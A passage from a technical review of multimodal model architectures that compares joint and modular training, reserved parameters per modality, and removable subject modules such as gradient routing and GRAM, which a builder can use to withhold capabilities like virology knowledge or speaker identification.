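The first term is the average loss of two separate models with N parameters each. C is the most that the joint model can gain from what the two types have in common. The last two terms are the cost of competition, which falls as the model and the dataset grow. Joint training is better overall, which the researchers call synergy, when

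C > A/N^α + B/(Dᵢ + Dⱼ)^β

This is a fairly demanding test, because the joint model has half as many parameters as the two separate models combined. The total computation is about the same.

The researchers used models with up to 6.7 billion parameters to predict that competition between speech and text would disappear at 30 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. They then trained a model of that size, and it clearly outperformed the separate speech and text models. This is some of the most relevant evidence for the workplace assistant, since most other studies use images.

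However, if C is positive, the formula always predicts a crossover to synergy in a large enough model, because C stays constant while the competition terms shrink. One successful prediction supports this for speech and text, but not necessarily for other pairs. The formula also averages over the two modalities, so one could improve while the other gets slightly worse.

### Information that only exists in combination

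Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, use "synergy" in a narrower sense. They divide the information that two inputs provide about an answer into four parts:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

R is available from either input, U₁ and U₂ each from only one of them, and S, the synergistic information, only from both together. For example, if someone in a meeting says "Great, another deadline" in a flat tone, the words alone sound positive and the tone alone is ambiguous, but together they suggest sarcasm.

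In the paper's most controlled experiment, a network received images and recordings of digits. One of its tasks was to add a digit it saw to a digit it heard and give the last digit of the sum, which requires both inputs. Only paired examples improved performance on this task. Unpaired images and recordings helped with the other tasks, provided the network also had enough pairs to learn to use both inputs at once.

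The network learned nothing about the sum until it had trained on about 2,900 different pairs, and on about 40,000 pairs in total, counting repeats. The loss on the sum fell by 0.60 nats when the researchers mixed pairs throughout training, but by only 0.15 nats when all the unpaired examples came first.

The second schedule resembles modular training, where paired data comes only at the end, so the result favours joint training for tasks that depend on combining modalities. However, the network was tiny and the tasks were artificial. The assistant may have few such tasks. Inferring sarcasm or mood requires combining words and tone, but those inferences are close to what the assistant has to avoid.

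### Text helps vision more than vision helps text

Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained models from scratch to predict text and generate images, so that knowledge in a pretrained language model could not affect the results. Most of the models still received images through a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder, which had itself been trained on images and text.

In one experiment, researchers trained models on every combination of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 billion tokens of text and of multimodal data. With the amount of multimodal data fixed, adding text always improved image generation. Part of this improvement is probably due to the tests, which require pictures that match written descriptions. Adding multimodal data made little difference to performance on text.

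In another experiment, researchers trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions and answers about images, and others on 20 billion tokens of that material plus 80 billion tokens of video, captioned images or plain text. The models trained on mixtures all gave better answers. Because every model trained on the same number of tokens, this is strong evidence that variety helps. It's weaker evidence for a shared representation, since such different kinds of data all helped.

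In the largest comparison, one model trained on 520 billion tokens of text, and another trained on the same text plus 520 billion tokens of video, captioned images and recordings of navigation. After fine-tuning on questions about images, the multimodal model did better. A builder who attaches an encoder to a finished language model starts with roughly the text-only model, so the result is evidence against the modular design. But the multimodal model had trained on twice as many tokens and had much more training on images. A builder could also add that image training after the text training, which the experiment didn't test.

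Tong and colleagues also compared joint models with single-task models at several computing budgets. These are the results at 10²¹ FLOPs. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

| Measure | Joint model | Single-task model |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on web text (lower is better) | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| Perplexity on a separate collection of notes (lower is better) | 23.7 | 23.8 |
| How well pictures match detailed descriptions (higher is better) | 0.622 | 0.598 |
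| Distance from real pictures (lower is better) | 39.3 | 41.5 |

The joint model's advantage over the text-only model on web text was only about 0.02 nats. In a second family of models, which activate a few small blocks of parameters for each token, the joint model was about 0.02 nats worse. Joint training therefore seems to have little effect on text.

Captions may explain the cases where performance on text got worse. Adding video to the training data did not harm performance on web text, but adding captioned images did. The researchers suggest that captions differ from ordinary text and that training on them shifts the model towards their style. Freezing the backbone would again avoid the problem.

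The Meta and Oxford researchers found a similar asymmetry. They kept the amount of visual data at 50 billion tokens and added between 0 and 200 billion tokens of text. With more text, the model did better on every group of questions about images. Text also reduced the loss when the model generated pictures without a written prompt, so better understanding of prompts cannot fully explain the improvement. Adding captioned images slightly worsened text performance, and adding image generation had no clear effect on text or on answering questions about images.

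The model given the most text was trained on 250 billion tokens in total, five times as many as the model given none. The researchers did not try using the same extra computing power to train on more images instead, so the results can't show whether text was the best use of it.

### Why plain colours improve a language model

Another of the researchers' experiments casts doubt on their suggestion that text helps because language captures the underlying structure of the world. They trained models on 50 billion tokens of text and 50 billion of images, and compared the models' text perplexity with that of a model trained on the text alone. Real photographs increased perplexity by 0.075 and video by 0.052. Single-colour images reduced it by 0.211, and random noise by 0.183.

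The same pattern held in reverse. Artificial text, in which each word was one letter repeated several times, improved image generation more than real web text did.

The researchers conclude that joint training always has some benefit, but that complex data hides it by competing for the model's capacity. That may be right, but plain blue squares contain no information about dogs or grammar, so their benefit has to come from something other than knowledge about the world, perhaps an effect on how the shared layers train. Better performance after adding a modality is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned common concepts. The researchers also used a single random seed for all their experiments, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

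In the same study, joint training also did better on almost every measure than training on text, image understanding and image generation one after another. This held whatever the order, even when each later stage repeated some of the earlier data. The result is a good reason not to train one network on each modality in turn. It is less relevant to modular systems, where each modality can have its own parameters and later training need not overwrite them.

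### Transfer makes capabilities harder to leave out

Transfer between kinds of training data helps a builder add a capability but makes it harder to withhold one. Tong and colleagues trained models to predict what a robot's camera would show after a movement. Adding 50 billion tokens of general video to 50 billion tokens of navigation data improved the model's planning more than adding another 50 billion tokens of navigation data did. With a fixed total of 200 billion tokens, the model performed nearly as well when navigation data made up about 1% of the mixture as when it made up more. To keep a model from learning to navigate, a builder would have to filter out almost all navigation data, and the model might still learn much of the skill from ordinary video.

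The Meta and Oxford researchers tested more directly what happens when a concept is missing from one kind of training. They trained models on computer-generated scenes of simple objects, both to draw the scenes from descriptions and to answer questions about them. In some runs, they removed a concept such as "yellow" from the questions and captions but kept it in the drawing task. These models did no better on questions about that concept than models that had never encountered it.

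Learning to answer questions about spatial relations, sizes and numbers of objects partly carried over to drawing. Learning to draw mostly didn't help with answering questions, although learning to draw scenes with several objects helped a little with counting them.

Even when the ability did not carry over at first, models that had learned to draw a color or shape later learned to answer questions about it much faster than models that had never encountered it. The researchers fine-tuned both groups for 2,000 steps on data that included the missing color or shape. Over that period, the models that had learned to draw it had an average accuracy 13 to 27 percentage points higher.

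The assistant's builder could face the same problem with emotion. If one network learned to speak in an angry voice but never learned to label anger in recordings, it might fail a test of emotion recognition but still be able to learn the skill quickly. A separate synthesiser avoids this, because the backbone never learns to produce the voice. The study's neutral result for image generation also suggests that leaving out a generative capability may do little harm to a model's other capabilities, although nobody has shown this for speech.

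### Separately trained models may converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are representing data in increasingly similar ways. The paper reports that as vision models and language models get larger, the distances between items become more alike in the two kinds of model. It attributes this to all these networks approaching the same statistical model of reality, which it calls "platonic" after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

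If this is true, a network can represent pictures and text compatibly without learning from them together, and a connector would only have to translate between two similar arrangements. Research on linear maps suggests the same. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) notes that Merullo and colleagues investigated simple linear maps from image features to a language model's text space in 2022. LLaVA's connector, a single matrix, is another such map.

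However, these maps don't prove that the networks converged independently, because captions had already influenced many of the image encoders. A fairer test would use an encoder trained without any text.

Gowda and colleagues show that a vision model can also benefit from language without joint pretraining. They trained image classifiers to match the similarities that a frozen language model gave to descriptions of the categories, by adding a penalty to the usual loss:

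λ · (1/N²) · ‖S(images) − S(descriptions)‖²

The two S terms are tables of similarities like those described above, for a batch of N images. On TinyImageNet, a standard image-classification test, accuracy rose from 58.7% to 65.6%. On CIFAR-100, another such test, it rose only from 77.0% to 77.6%. After training, the classifier works without the language model, so a builder can leave the language model out of the finished system.

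The researchers also tried placing a frozen block from a language model inside the classifier. This raised accuracy slightly on TinyImageNet, to 60.0%, but reduced it on CIFAR-100, to 74.1%. Separately trained networks are therefore not similar enough for a builder to expect every combination to improve accuracy.

### Disputes about the convergence

Two networks can have a high similarity score without sharing any knowledge. In a space with thousands of dimensions, randomly chosen vectors are almost perpendicular. Two unrelated networks could therefore produce nearly identical tables of pairwise similarities, with ones on the diagonal and values near zero everywhere else. The score would hardly change if researchers shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the photographs.

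In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) re-examine the evidence that models' representations converge. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), they calibrate similarity scores against those for randomly paired inputs, so a high score is evidence of convergence only if it's well above the score for random pairs.

Whether models appear to converge also depends on the measure used. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but notes that different measures give inconsistent results and that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging towards. *From Plato to Aristotle* proposes that each measure detects a different kind of agreement, so two networks can match on one measure but not another.

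*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the more philosophical objection that measures based on correlations can't determine what a representation is about. If two networks respond strongly to pictures of dogs, both might be detecting the dogs, or both might be detecting the grass that often surrounds the dogs. The paper suggests that analysing how a network uses its representations in tasks would give stronger evidence.

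Testing on tasks would also be more useful to people who build systems. Two networks might both represent a pear as more similar to an apple than to a car, but the developer of a reading aid needs to know whether the connector preserves the price printed on a card. Even strong convergence would not guarantee this, and joint training might be unnecessary even if convergence were weak, because a connector with several layers can learn a more complicated map than a single matrix can. Whether the hypothesis is true mainly affects how much the connector has to learn.

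Convergence is a disadvantage for control, because the more easily separately trained parts fit together, the less protection a builder gets from leaving one out. Customers who have the weights of the assistant's backbone can attach their own audio encoder. If language models and audio encoders already represent things in similar ways, this might take only a small connector and relatively little data, as it did when the first version of LLaVA connected an image encoder to a language model with a single matrix.

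## Reserving parameters for each modality inside one network

Modalities that share every parameter can help one another, but they also compete. Some developers therefore share the attention step but reserve other parameters for each modality. A developer who wants to withhold capabilities might then be able to remove one modality by deleting its parameters, and leave the rest working.

### Fixed rules and learned routers

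The feed-forward step is the easiest part to divide because it processes each token separately. In a mixture of experts, a layer contains several alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only one or a few of them. This adds parameters without adding much computation per token. Tong and colleagues' default model has one block for text and one for images. It contains 2.3 billion parameters, but each token uses only 1.5 billion.

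Under a fixed rule, image tokens always go to the image expert and text tokens to the text expert. A learned router instead calculates a score for every expert e from the token's vector x:

g(e) = exp(w(e)·x) / Σₘ exp(w(m)·x)

The token goes to the experts with the highest scores. Training adjusts the vectors w along with the experts, and the router receives no label marking which tokens come from images. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, because otherwise a few experts may receive nearly all the tokens.

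Shukor and colleagues compared a learned router with a fixed rule in early-fusion models that take in images and text but produce only text. With the learned router, each token used one of eight experts. With the fixed rule, each layer seems to have had two blocks, one per modality. The learned router achieved significantly lower loss on captioned images and on documents with interleaved pictures. But eight experts hold more parameters than two blocks, so the extra capacity could explain some or all of the advantage.

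The learned mixture also beat an ordinary network with the same number of active parameters, though its lead shrank as the models grew. At 1.5 billion parameters, after fine-tuning, it averaged 48.2% on questions about images, compared with 47.6% for the ordinary early-fusion model.

### How experts divide the work

A learned router may still separate the modalities without instructions to do so. To measure this, Shukor and colleagues calculated a specialisation score for each layer. If p is the share of an expert's tokens that are text, the entropy of its text/image split is

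H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

and its score is 1 − H(p). An expert that handles only one modality scores 1, and one with an even split scores 0. The layer's score is the average over its experts. For example, suppose a layer has four experts:

| Text share of the expert's tokens | H(p) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.28 |

The layer scores about 0.45, but the score depends on the mixture of tokens as well as on the router. If 80% of all tokens were text, even an expert that received tokens at random would score 0.28.

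In a model with one billion active parameters, the score was high in the early layers, fell in the middle and rose again in the last layers. The first layer had the most experts devoted to a single modality. Shukor and colleagues suggest that the middle layers hold more abstract features, which apply to both text and images.

Tong and colleagues trained a larger mixture, with 256 experts per layer and 16 active for each token, on a trillion tokens. Its early layers also had specialised experts, but most of them handled text. Experts for images and experts for both modalities became more common in later layers. The patterns don't match, possibly because Tong's images had already passed through a pretrained encoder, which does some of the early visual processing, and because Tong's model generates images as well as text.

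Overall, the router assigned far more experts to text than to images, despite a penalty meant to even out how much each expert was used. This fits the researchers' scaling results, in which text benefited more from extra parameters and images more from extra data.

These findings suggest that it would be hard to remove vision by deleting experts. Deleting only the image specialists would leave the shared experts, which also process images, while deleting the shared experts would damage text. A fixed rule avoids this problem, but a builder needs to know how much it reduces performance.

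### Why the comparisons disagree

Other researchers have found that fixed rules work better. *Mixture-of-Transformers* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives each modality its own feed-forward blocks, its own layer normalisation (a step that rescales vectors) and its own matrices for computing queries, keys and values. Only the attention step spans all the modalities.

At seven billion parameters, this design matched an ordinary network's validation losses on text and images with 55.8% of the computation. When the researchers added speech, it matched the ordinary network on speech with 37.2% of the computation. It also beat a learned mixture of four experts on images and speech, and did about as well on text.

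MoMa, another 2024 design, reserves groups of feed-forward experts for each modality and uses a learned router within each group. The MoMa paper also reported savings over ordinary networks. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work of this kind as evidence that a simple rule based on modality can outperform a learned router.

The comparisons differ in several ways:

| | Shukor and colleagues | Liang and colleagues | Tong and colleagues |
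|---|---|---|---|
| What the fixed rule separates | Feed-forward blocks | Nearly everything except the attention step | Feed-forward blocks in one model, nearly everything except the attention step in another |
| Learned alternative | Eight experts | Four experts | Many small experts |
| What the models produce | Text | Text and images, and speech in some runs | Text and images |
| Which did better | Learned router | Fixed rule on images and speech, about equal on text | Learned router |

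The type of output can't be the whole explanation, because Tong's models generate images and still did better with a learned router. The number of parameters can't explain Liang's result either, since the learned mixture had more parameters and performed worse.

The routing method is a more likely cause. In Liang's learned mixture, the router selected tokens for each expert, whereas in Shukor's, it selected an expert for each token. With Liang's method, a token's route can depend on later tokens, which aren't available when the model is generating text. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this could make their learned mixture look better than it is, but add that the mixture could also look worse, because the router may distribute tokens badly when the test data differs from the training data. Their mixture did beat the ordinary network on speech during training but fell behind it on new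 recordings.

Liang's fixed rule also had the advantage of separating the attention matrices, which Shukor's did not. In a test at 880 million parameters, separating the feed-forward blocks brought the largest gain. Separating the query, key and value matrices as well saved roughly another 33% of the computing power for images and 10% for text. Separating layer normalisation made almost no further difference.

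In Tong's comparison, the learned router probably benefited from having more parameters to work with. With the same image encoder, perplexity on web text was 15.06 for the model with one feed-forward block per modality and 12.49 for the learned mixture, a difference of about 0.19 nats. But the mixtures in that study typically had 13.5 billion parameters in total, nearly six times as many as the model with separate blocks. When the researchers increased the number of experts from 32 to 1,008 and kept 16 active, text and image generation both improved with the same computation per token. Extra experts therefore help regardless of how the developer assigns them.

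To isolate the effect of routing, researchers would need to give both designs the same experts. Tong and colleagues came close to this in a small experiment with 256 experts. Reserving one always-active expert for text and another for images reduced perplexity from 14.80 to 14.79. The gain is negligible, but it suggests that a little fixed separation does no harm.

A builder can also combine the two methods. Liang and colleagues kept the fixed boundary between modalities but added a learned mixture of four experts within the text parameters. This improved performance on text beyond either method alone and did not reduce performance on images. These preliminary results suggest that a builder can keep a clean boundary around each modality and still benefit from learned routing within it.

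How much merging modalities hurts performance also matters for the workplace assistant. In models with 443 million active parameters, sharing parameters between text and speech raised the loss on both. Sharing also reduced the total number of parameters, so competition between text and speech may not be the only cause.

### Adding images to a frozen language model

Unlike these networks, which all train their text parameters alongside the others, LMFusion (introduced earlier as LLaMaFusion) keeps its text parameters frozen. Shi, Han and colleagues (2024) started with the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama-3 and copied its transformer layers for images. They trained only the copy, together with small networks that convert images into vectors and back. The model writes text one token at a time but produces images by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps.

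Deleting the image parameters restores Llama-3 exactly. In each layer, the attention step gives text token i the output

o(i) = Σ(text tokens j) a(i,j)·v(j) + Σ(image tokens j) a(i,j)·v(j)

where v(j) is the value vector of token j and the weights a(i,j) add up to one across both sums. If the input contains no image, the second sum is empty and the weights add up to one over the text alone. Llama-3 would calculate the same weights, because the text tokens' queries and keys come from its original parameters. The frozen feed-forward block then receives the same vector as in Llama-3 and gives the same result. Every layer therefore passes on identical vectors, and the final probabilities are identical too.

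The argument holds even if the image parameters are present, as long as they are unused. Given only text, the complete LMFusion model already behaves like Llama-3, and their scores on three language tests are the same to the decimal. When the input includes an image, the text vectors change because they draw on the image tokens through attention.

This guarantee depends on freezing. In Mixture-of-Transformers, a developer could delete the image parameters and still have a working text model, but there is no earlier text model for it to match. The text and image parameters were trained together, and training on captions shaped both.

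Shi and colleagues compared LMFusion with Transfusion, a seven-billion-parameter model that some of the same researchers had trained from scratch on equal amounts of text and image data. LMFusion was trained on the same collection of images but needed no further text training, so it used about half as much computing power.

| Measure | Transfusion | LMFusion, half the computing power | LMFusion, equal computing power |
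|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, a language test (higher is better) | 51.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Caption quality (higher is better) | 32.0 | 38.3 | 38.4 |
| Distance from real pictures (lower is better) | 14.4 | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| The same, with a method that strengthens the prompt's influence | 8.70 | 8.75 | 8.61 |

LMFusion was much better at language and captions, but the two models were about equal at generating images. Doubling LMFusion's training made little difference to any score.

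The comparison of computing power leaves out Llama-3's training on more than 15 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation, that took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, compared with about 2.1 × 10²² for all of Transfusion's training. LMFusion therefore needs little additional computing power if a developer can download Llama-3, but the results don't show that separate training is more efficient overall. They also don't isolate the benefit of reserved parameters, because the image parameters were initially copied from the trained Llama-3.

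Shi and colleagues addressed that with further tests on Llama-3. With a single set of parameters, a lower learning rate for the text components helped preserve language ability but slowed learning about images. Separating only the feed-forward blocks by modality worked better than sharing everything, and separating the attention matrices as well worked better still.

LMFusion has about twice as many parameters as Transfusion, so it needs more memory to run, although each token passes through only half of them.

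### Separating seeing from drawing

Later designs have kept the frozen model but changed what they add to it. *X-Fusion* (Mo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) attaches a parallel stack of vision layers to a frozen language model. The researchers report that this design consistently beat alternative architectures at both describing and generating images, and that training on image descriptions also improved the images it generated. Because the same stack handles both tasks, deleting it removes both abilities.

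*LightFusion* (2025) adds image generation and editing to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which can already interpret images. The original model stays frozen, which preserves its ability to answer questions about pictures. LightFusion scores 83.5 on MMBench and 58.6 on MMMU, two tests of image understanding. Shi and colleagues similarly extended LLaVA-NeXT, a later version of LLaVA, to generate images.

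This boundary is useful for control because it falls within a modality. The maker of the reading aid could use the frozen model to describe rooms and leave out the parameters that generate pictures. A learned router is unlikely to provide the same boundary. In Tong's mixture, the experts that were most active when the model described images were also the most active when it drew them, with a correlation of at least 0.90 in every layer compared. Deleting the experts used for drawing would therefore damage the model's ability to describe images. The maker could remove the decoder that turns vectors into pixels, but that would only disconnect the ability to draw, not remove it from the network.

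### What a builder can remove

With a frozen backbone and reserved parameters, a builder can remove a whole modality and know precisely what remains. This is a stronger guarantee than most designs offer, but it isn't new, because deleting Flamingo's added layers also restores its original language model. A customer who has the weights can still train new image parameters or attach an encoder.

Reserved parameters are much less useful for the assistant, which has to process speech but must not infer emotion or identify speakers. The same speech parameters would be used for transcription, emotion inference and speaker identification, so deleting them would end all three. The shared attention step also lets text tokens take in information from the speech vectors in every layer, so any trace of the speaker's mood in those vectors can reach the text parameters.

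What enters the speech parameters matters more. Liang and colleagues converted speech into 25 tokens a second from a list of 500, which limits the channel to

25 × log₂ 500 ≈ 224 bits per second

That rate is far lower than an ordinary audio encoder's, but it is close to the rate at which Zhou's probe could still identify many speakers from HuBERT's output. The builder would also have to test whether these tokens carry tone and speaker identity.

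A fixed rule for assigning tokens to parameters can separate only tokens with different labels. A developer knows whether each token is text, speech or part of an image, and whether the model is reading the image or generating it. But transcription, emotion recognition and speaker identification all use the same speech tokens, so a rule based on modality sends them to the same parameters. To separate skills or subjects, the developer needs a different label, such as the topic of each training document.

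## Training one network with removable modules

Developers can label training documents by subject and use the labels to control which parameters learn from each document. If most of what a network learns about virology ends up in one set of parameters, deleting that set should leave a model that knows little virology. With several such modules in one network, developers could delete different combinations to get many models with different capabilities from one training run. But virology papers also teach grammar, statistics and general biology, which the rest of the network needs.

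### Giving each domain its own expert

DEMix (Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) gives each domain of text its own feed-forward expert in every layer. According to *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), disabling an expert gives roughly the model that training without its domain would have produced. But during training, each text passes only through its own domain's expert, so every expert has to learn the basics of language from its own domain's text, and an expert for a small domain learns them badly.

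FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, lets organisations contribute to a shared model without handing over their data. Each organisation trains an expert on its own documents alongside a frozen copy of a public model, and the developers then combine the experts into one mixture. Anyone who runs the model can leave out an expert and lose only what that organisation's data added. FlexOlmo's removable parts therefore come from separate training rather than joint training.

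### Controlling where a network learns

Cloud and colleagues wanted to create removable parts inside a network that trains in a single run. Training sends an error signal back through the network, and gradient routing blocks it in chosen places, depending on the data. If a is a number that the network computes and m is a mask, the network uses

output = m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

Here stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no error signal through. The output equals a for any m, so the mask m doesn't affect the model's predictions, but it multiplies the error signal that reaches the parameters that produce a. If m is zero for virology text, those parameters learn nothing from that text through this path.

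In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from stories about forests and trees, which made up 20% of the data. Using a method called gradient routing, they added extra neurons to some layers, directed what the model learned from words in the forest stories to those neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. When every forest story was labelled, data filtering was the most robust method. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, but the model became worse at other stories. DEMix removed nothing unless every label was present.

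The researchers attribute the advantage over filtering to an effect they call absorption. Suppose labelled papers have taught a module to raise the probability p of the correct next word from 0.1 to 0.8 in sentences about herpes. The error signal for that word is proportional to 1 − p, which is now 0.2 instead of 0.9, so the rest of the network learns much less from an unlabelled herpes paper. This requires the module to be active when the network trains on the unlabelled paper, so it cannot happen in DEMix, which sends such a paper only to the general expert.

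Absorption can also extend to related words. In another experiment, the researchers routed learning about the word "California" to a single position in the model's vectors. After training, the words most strongly associated with that position included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers had not routed.

Deletion can also damage the rest of the model. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a small group of neurons. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 nats on hazardous biology text and even more, by 1.94 nats, on ordinary web text. After brief repair training on web text and retraining on two biology passages, the loss was still 0.18 nats higher on biology text and 0.03 nats higher on web text. The lasting damage was therefore mainly to biology, but the model needed the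 repair to be usable again.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced this damage by training the rest of the network to work without the module. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves some attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject. Text the developer has labelled as unwanted passes through the whole network but changes only the reserved parameters. Text labelled as acceptable passes through with the reserved parameters switched off. Text with an uncertain label trains all the parameters as usual.

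The last rule matters because a huge collection of text is difficult to label. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Filtering with it would remove over 8% of the training data.

The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. At any given level of general performance, their method removed more of this knowledge than filtering out the biology articles did, and more than a stricter filter that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. However, the model needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same general performance.

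They then retrained the models on biology until each matched the biology loss of an ordinary model. The model with masked gradients needed 92 million tokens, the same as the strictly filtered model, and the model with the weaker filter needed 85 million. An ordinary model needed only 13 million after representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which changes a trained model so that text on the unwanted subject produces meaningless internal vectors. This suggests that RMU had mostly hidden the biology, whereas masking had kept much of it out of the remaining parameters.

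### How GRAM works

Selective gradient masking reserved parameters for one subject. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to several subjects that a developer can switch on and off independently. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), keeps the usual feed-forward block in each layer, which they call the core, and adds a small module for each subject. The layer's output is

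h(out) = E₁(h(in)) + m₂E₂(h(in)) + … + m_N E_N(h(in))

E₁ is the core, which is always active. E₂ to E_N are the modules, and each module's m is 1 if it's on and 0 if it's off. No learned router selects the modules. A version for virologists would add the virology module's output to the core's in every layer, and a version for the public would use the core alone.

During training, the label on each batch determines which parts are active and which parts learn:

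| Batch | Active parts | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General text | The core, and sometimes one randomly chosen module | Every active part |
| Text on one of the subjects | The core and that subject's module | The module always, the core sometimes |

The core is everything the subjects share, including the attention layers. Training on a batch from one subject leaves out the other subjects' modules, so the cybersecurity module is never trained on virology papers.

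Developers can adjust three settings. The *auxiliary factor* controls how often text on a subject appears in training. *Auxiliary spread* is the probability that this text also changes the core. *Core robustness* is the probability that a batch of general text activates a random module, which trains the core to work with and without modules.

### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues needed to compare losses across subjects and model sizes. A difference of 0.1 nats can represent a little training or a great deal, because loss falls more and more slowly as training continues. They therefore convert each loss into an amount of training. The compute ratio is

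(baseline training needed to reach this model's loss) / (all of the baseline's training)

The baseline is an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the data. Suppose its loss on virology text is 3.215 nats at step 5,000 and 3.00 nats when training ends at step 10,000. If a GRAM model without its virology module also has a loss of 3.215 nats on that text, its compute ratio is 5,000/10,000, or 0.5.

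To find the step for any loss, the researchers fit a curve to the baseline's progress,

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

where s is the number of steps and A, s₀ and α are fitted constants. Solving for s gives

s = (A/L)^(1/α) − s₀

If α is 0.1 and s₀ is zero, the ratio in the example is (3.00/3.215)¹⁰, which is again about 0.5. A loss only 7% higher therefore halves the ratio. A model that does better than the finished baseline has a ratio above 1.

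Much of the improvement on any subject comes from learning ordinary language, so even a model that has never trained on virology papers can have a fairly high ratio on virology. A ratio of 0.5 therefore does not mean that the model has kept half its ability in the subject. The best comparison is with a model trained on filtered data.

### Shared learning against isolation

Roland and colleagues first tested GRAM with 26-million-parameter models and about two million children's stories on 48 topics. They gave four topics, including alien encounters, their own modules. In one test, the model continued a story about a boy who hears a strange whirring sound before dawn. The boy found a small, glowing alien when the alien module was on, and saw tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

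The researchers then varied auxiliary spread, with these average compute ratios:

| Auxiliary spread | General stories | Topics with the module on | Topics with the module off | Module off, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

With a spread of 1, the four topics always train the core, much as in joint training. The model performs better on everything, including the topics it is supposed to lack, and a little retraining almost completely restores its performance on those topics. This is direct evidence that the shared learning in joint training improves the model but also puts the withheld capability into parameters that the developer has to keep. The researchers recommend a spread between 0.3 and 0.5.

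Core robustness also works best at a moderate value. At 0, the ratio on general stories was 0.98 with all modules off but only 0.87 with one on, because the modules had never processed general text. At 1, the core came to depend on having a module active, and its ratio fell to 0.79 with all modules off.

### How GRAM compares with other methods

The story experiment also compared GRAM with five alternatives. One was MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to give every possible next word equal probability on unwanted text. Another was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a trained matrix W and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. The researchers trained a core model without the four topics, then trained one pair of matrices, called an adapter, for each topic. They also fine-tuned a complete copy of the core model for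 each topic.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics withheld | Withheld topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuned copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering on every measure. MaxEnt left more knowledge of the withheld topics intact, and retraining on 128 sequences from each topic restored nearly all of what it had removed. The LoRA models lost more knowledge of the withheld topics, but they were also worse at general stories, so some of that loss comes from weaker language ability. DEMix's low scores on withheld topics are weak evidence that it removed that knowledge specifically, because the whole model performed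 poorly.

The next experiment used 800-million-parameter models and subjects that a developer might actually want to restrict. The researchers trained on about 16 billion tokens of general text and code, plus 160 million tokens split evenly among virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. They included general scientific papers in the core data so that a module could not improve its score just by learning how papers are formatted.

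GRAM and the LoRA adapters both performed about as well as filtering on general text, kept subjects and withheld subjects. With the virology module on, GRAM's compute ratio for virology was about 0.98, compared with about 0.95 for the virology LoRA adapter. The researchers then retrained each model on about half a million tokens from each withheld subject, roughly 1.3% of the original amount. The retraining undid most of MaxEnt's unlearning but had much less effect on GRAM.

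LoRA's success weakens the case for training modules from the start. A developer who can train a core model on filtered data and add adapters later may not need GRAM's more complicated procedure. But Roland and colleagues point out that their experiment favours adapters, because each subject had little data and the adapters trained only briefly. With all four modules or adapters active, GRAM kept its performance on virology, while LoRA became worse on general text and every subject.

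The type of module doesn't explain this. In tests with 100-million-parameter models, the researchers used adapters with GRAM and small feed-forward modules with the other method. Performance depended on how they trained the modules and hardly at all on which type they used.

### Sixteen versions from one run

A developer can switch each of the four modules on or off independently, so one GRAM model offers

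2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 profiles

The 16 profiles range from general knowledge alone to general knowledge plus all four subjects. Filtering would need a separate training run for each profile. GRAM uses about the same computing power as one ordinary run, however many profiles there are. If its results hold at larger scales, GRAM removes the computing advantage that separately trained modules have when a builder needs several versions.

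Training one network with removable modules also saves storage. Each module at this size has 49.2 million parameters, so the complete model has about one billion, compared with 12.8 billion for 16 separate models. A developer who runs the model on its own servers can switch modules on or off for each customer, while one who gives customers the weights can delete modules first so that customers cannot simply switch them back on.

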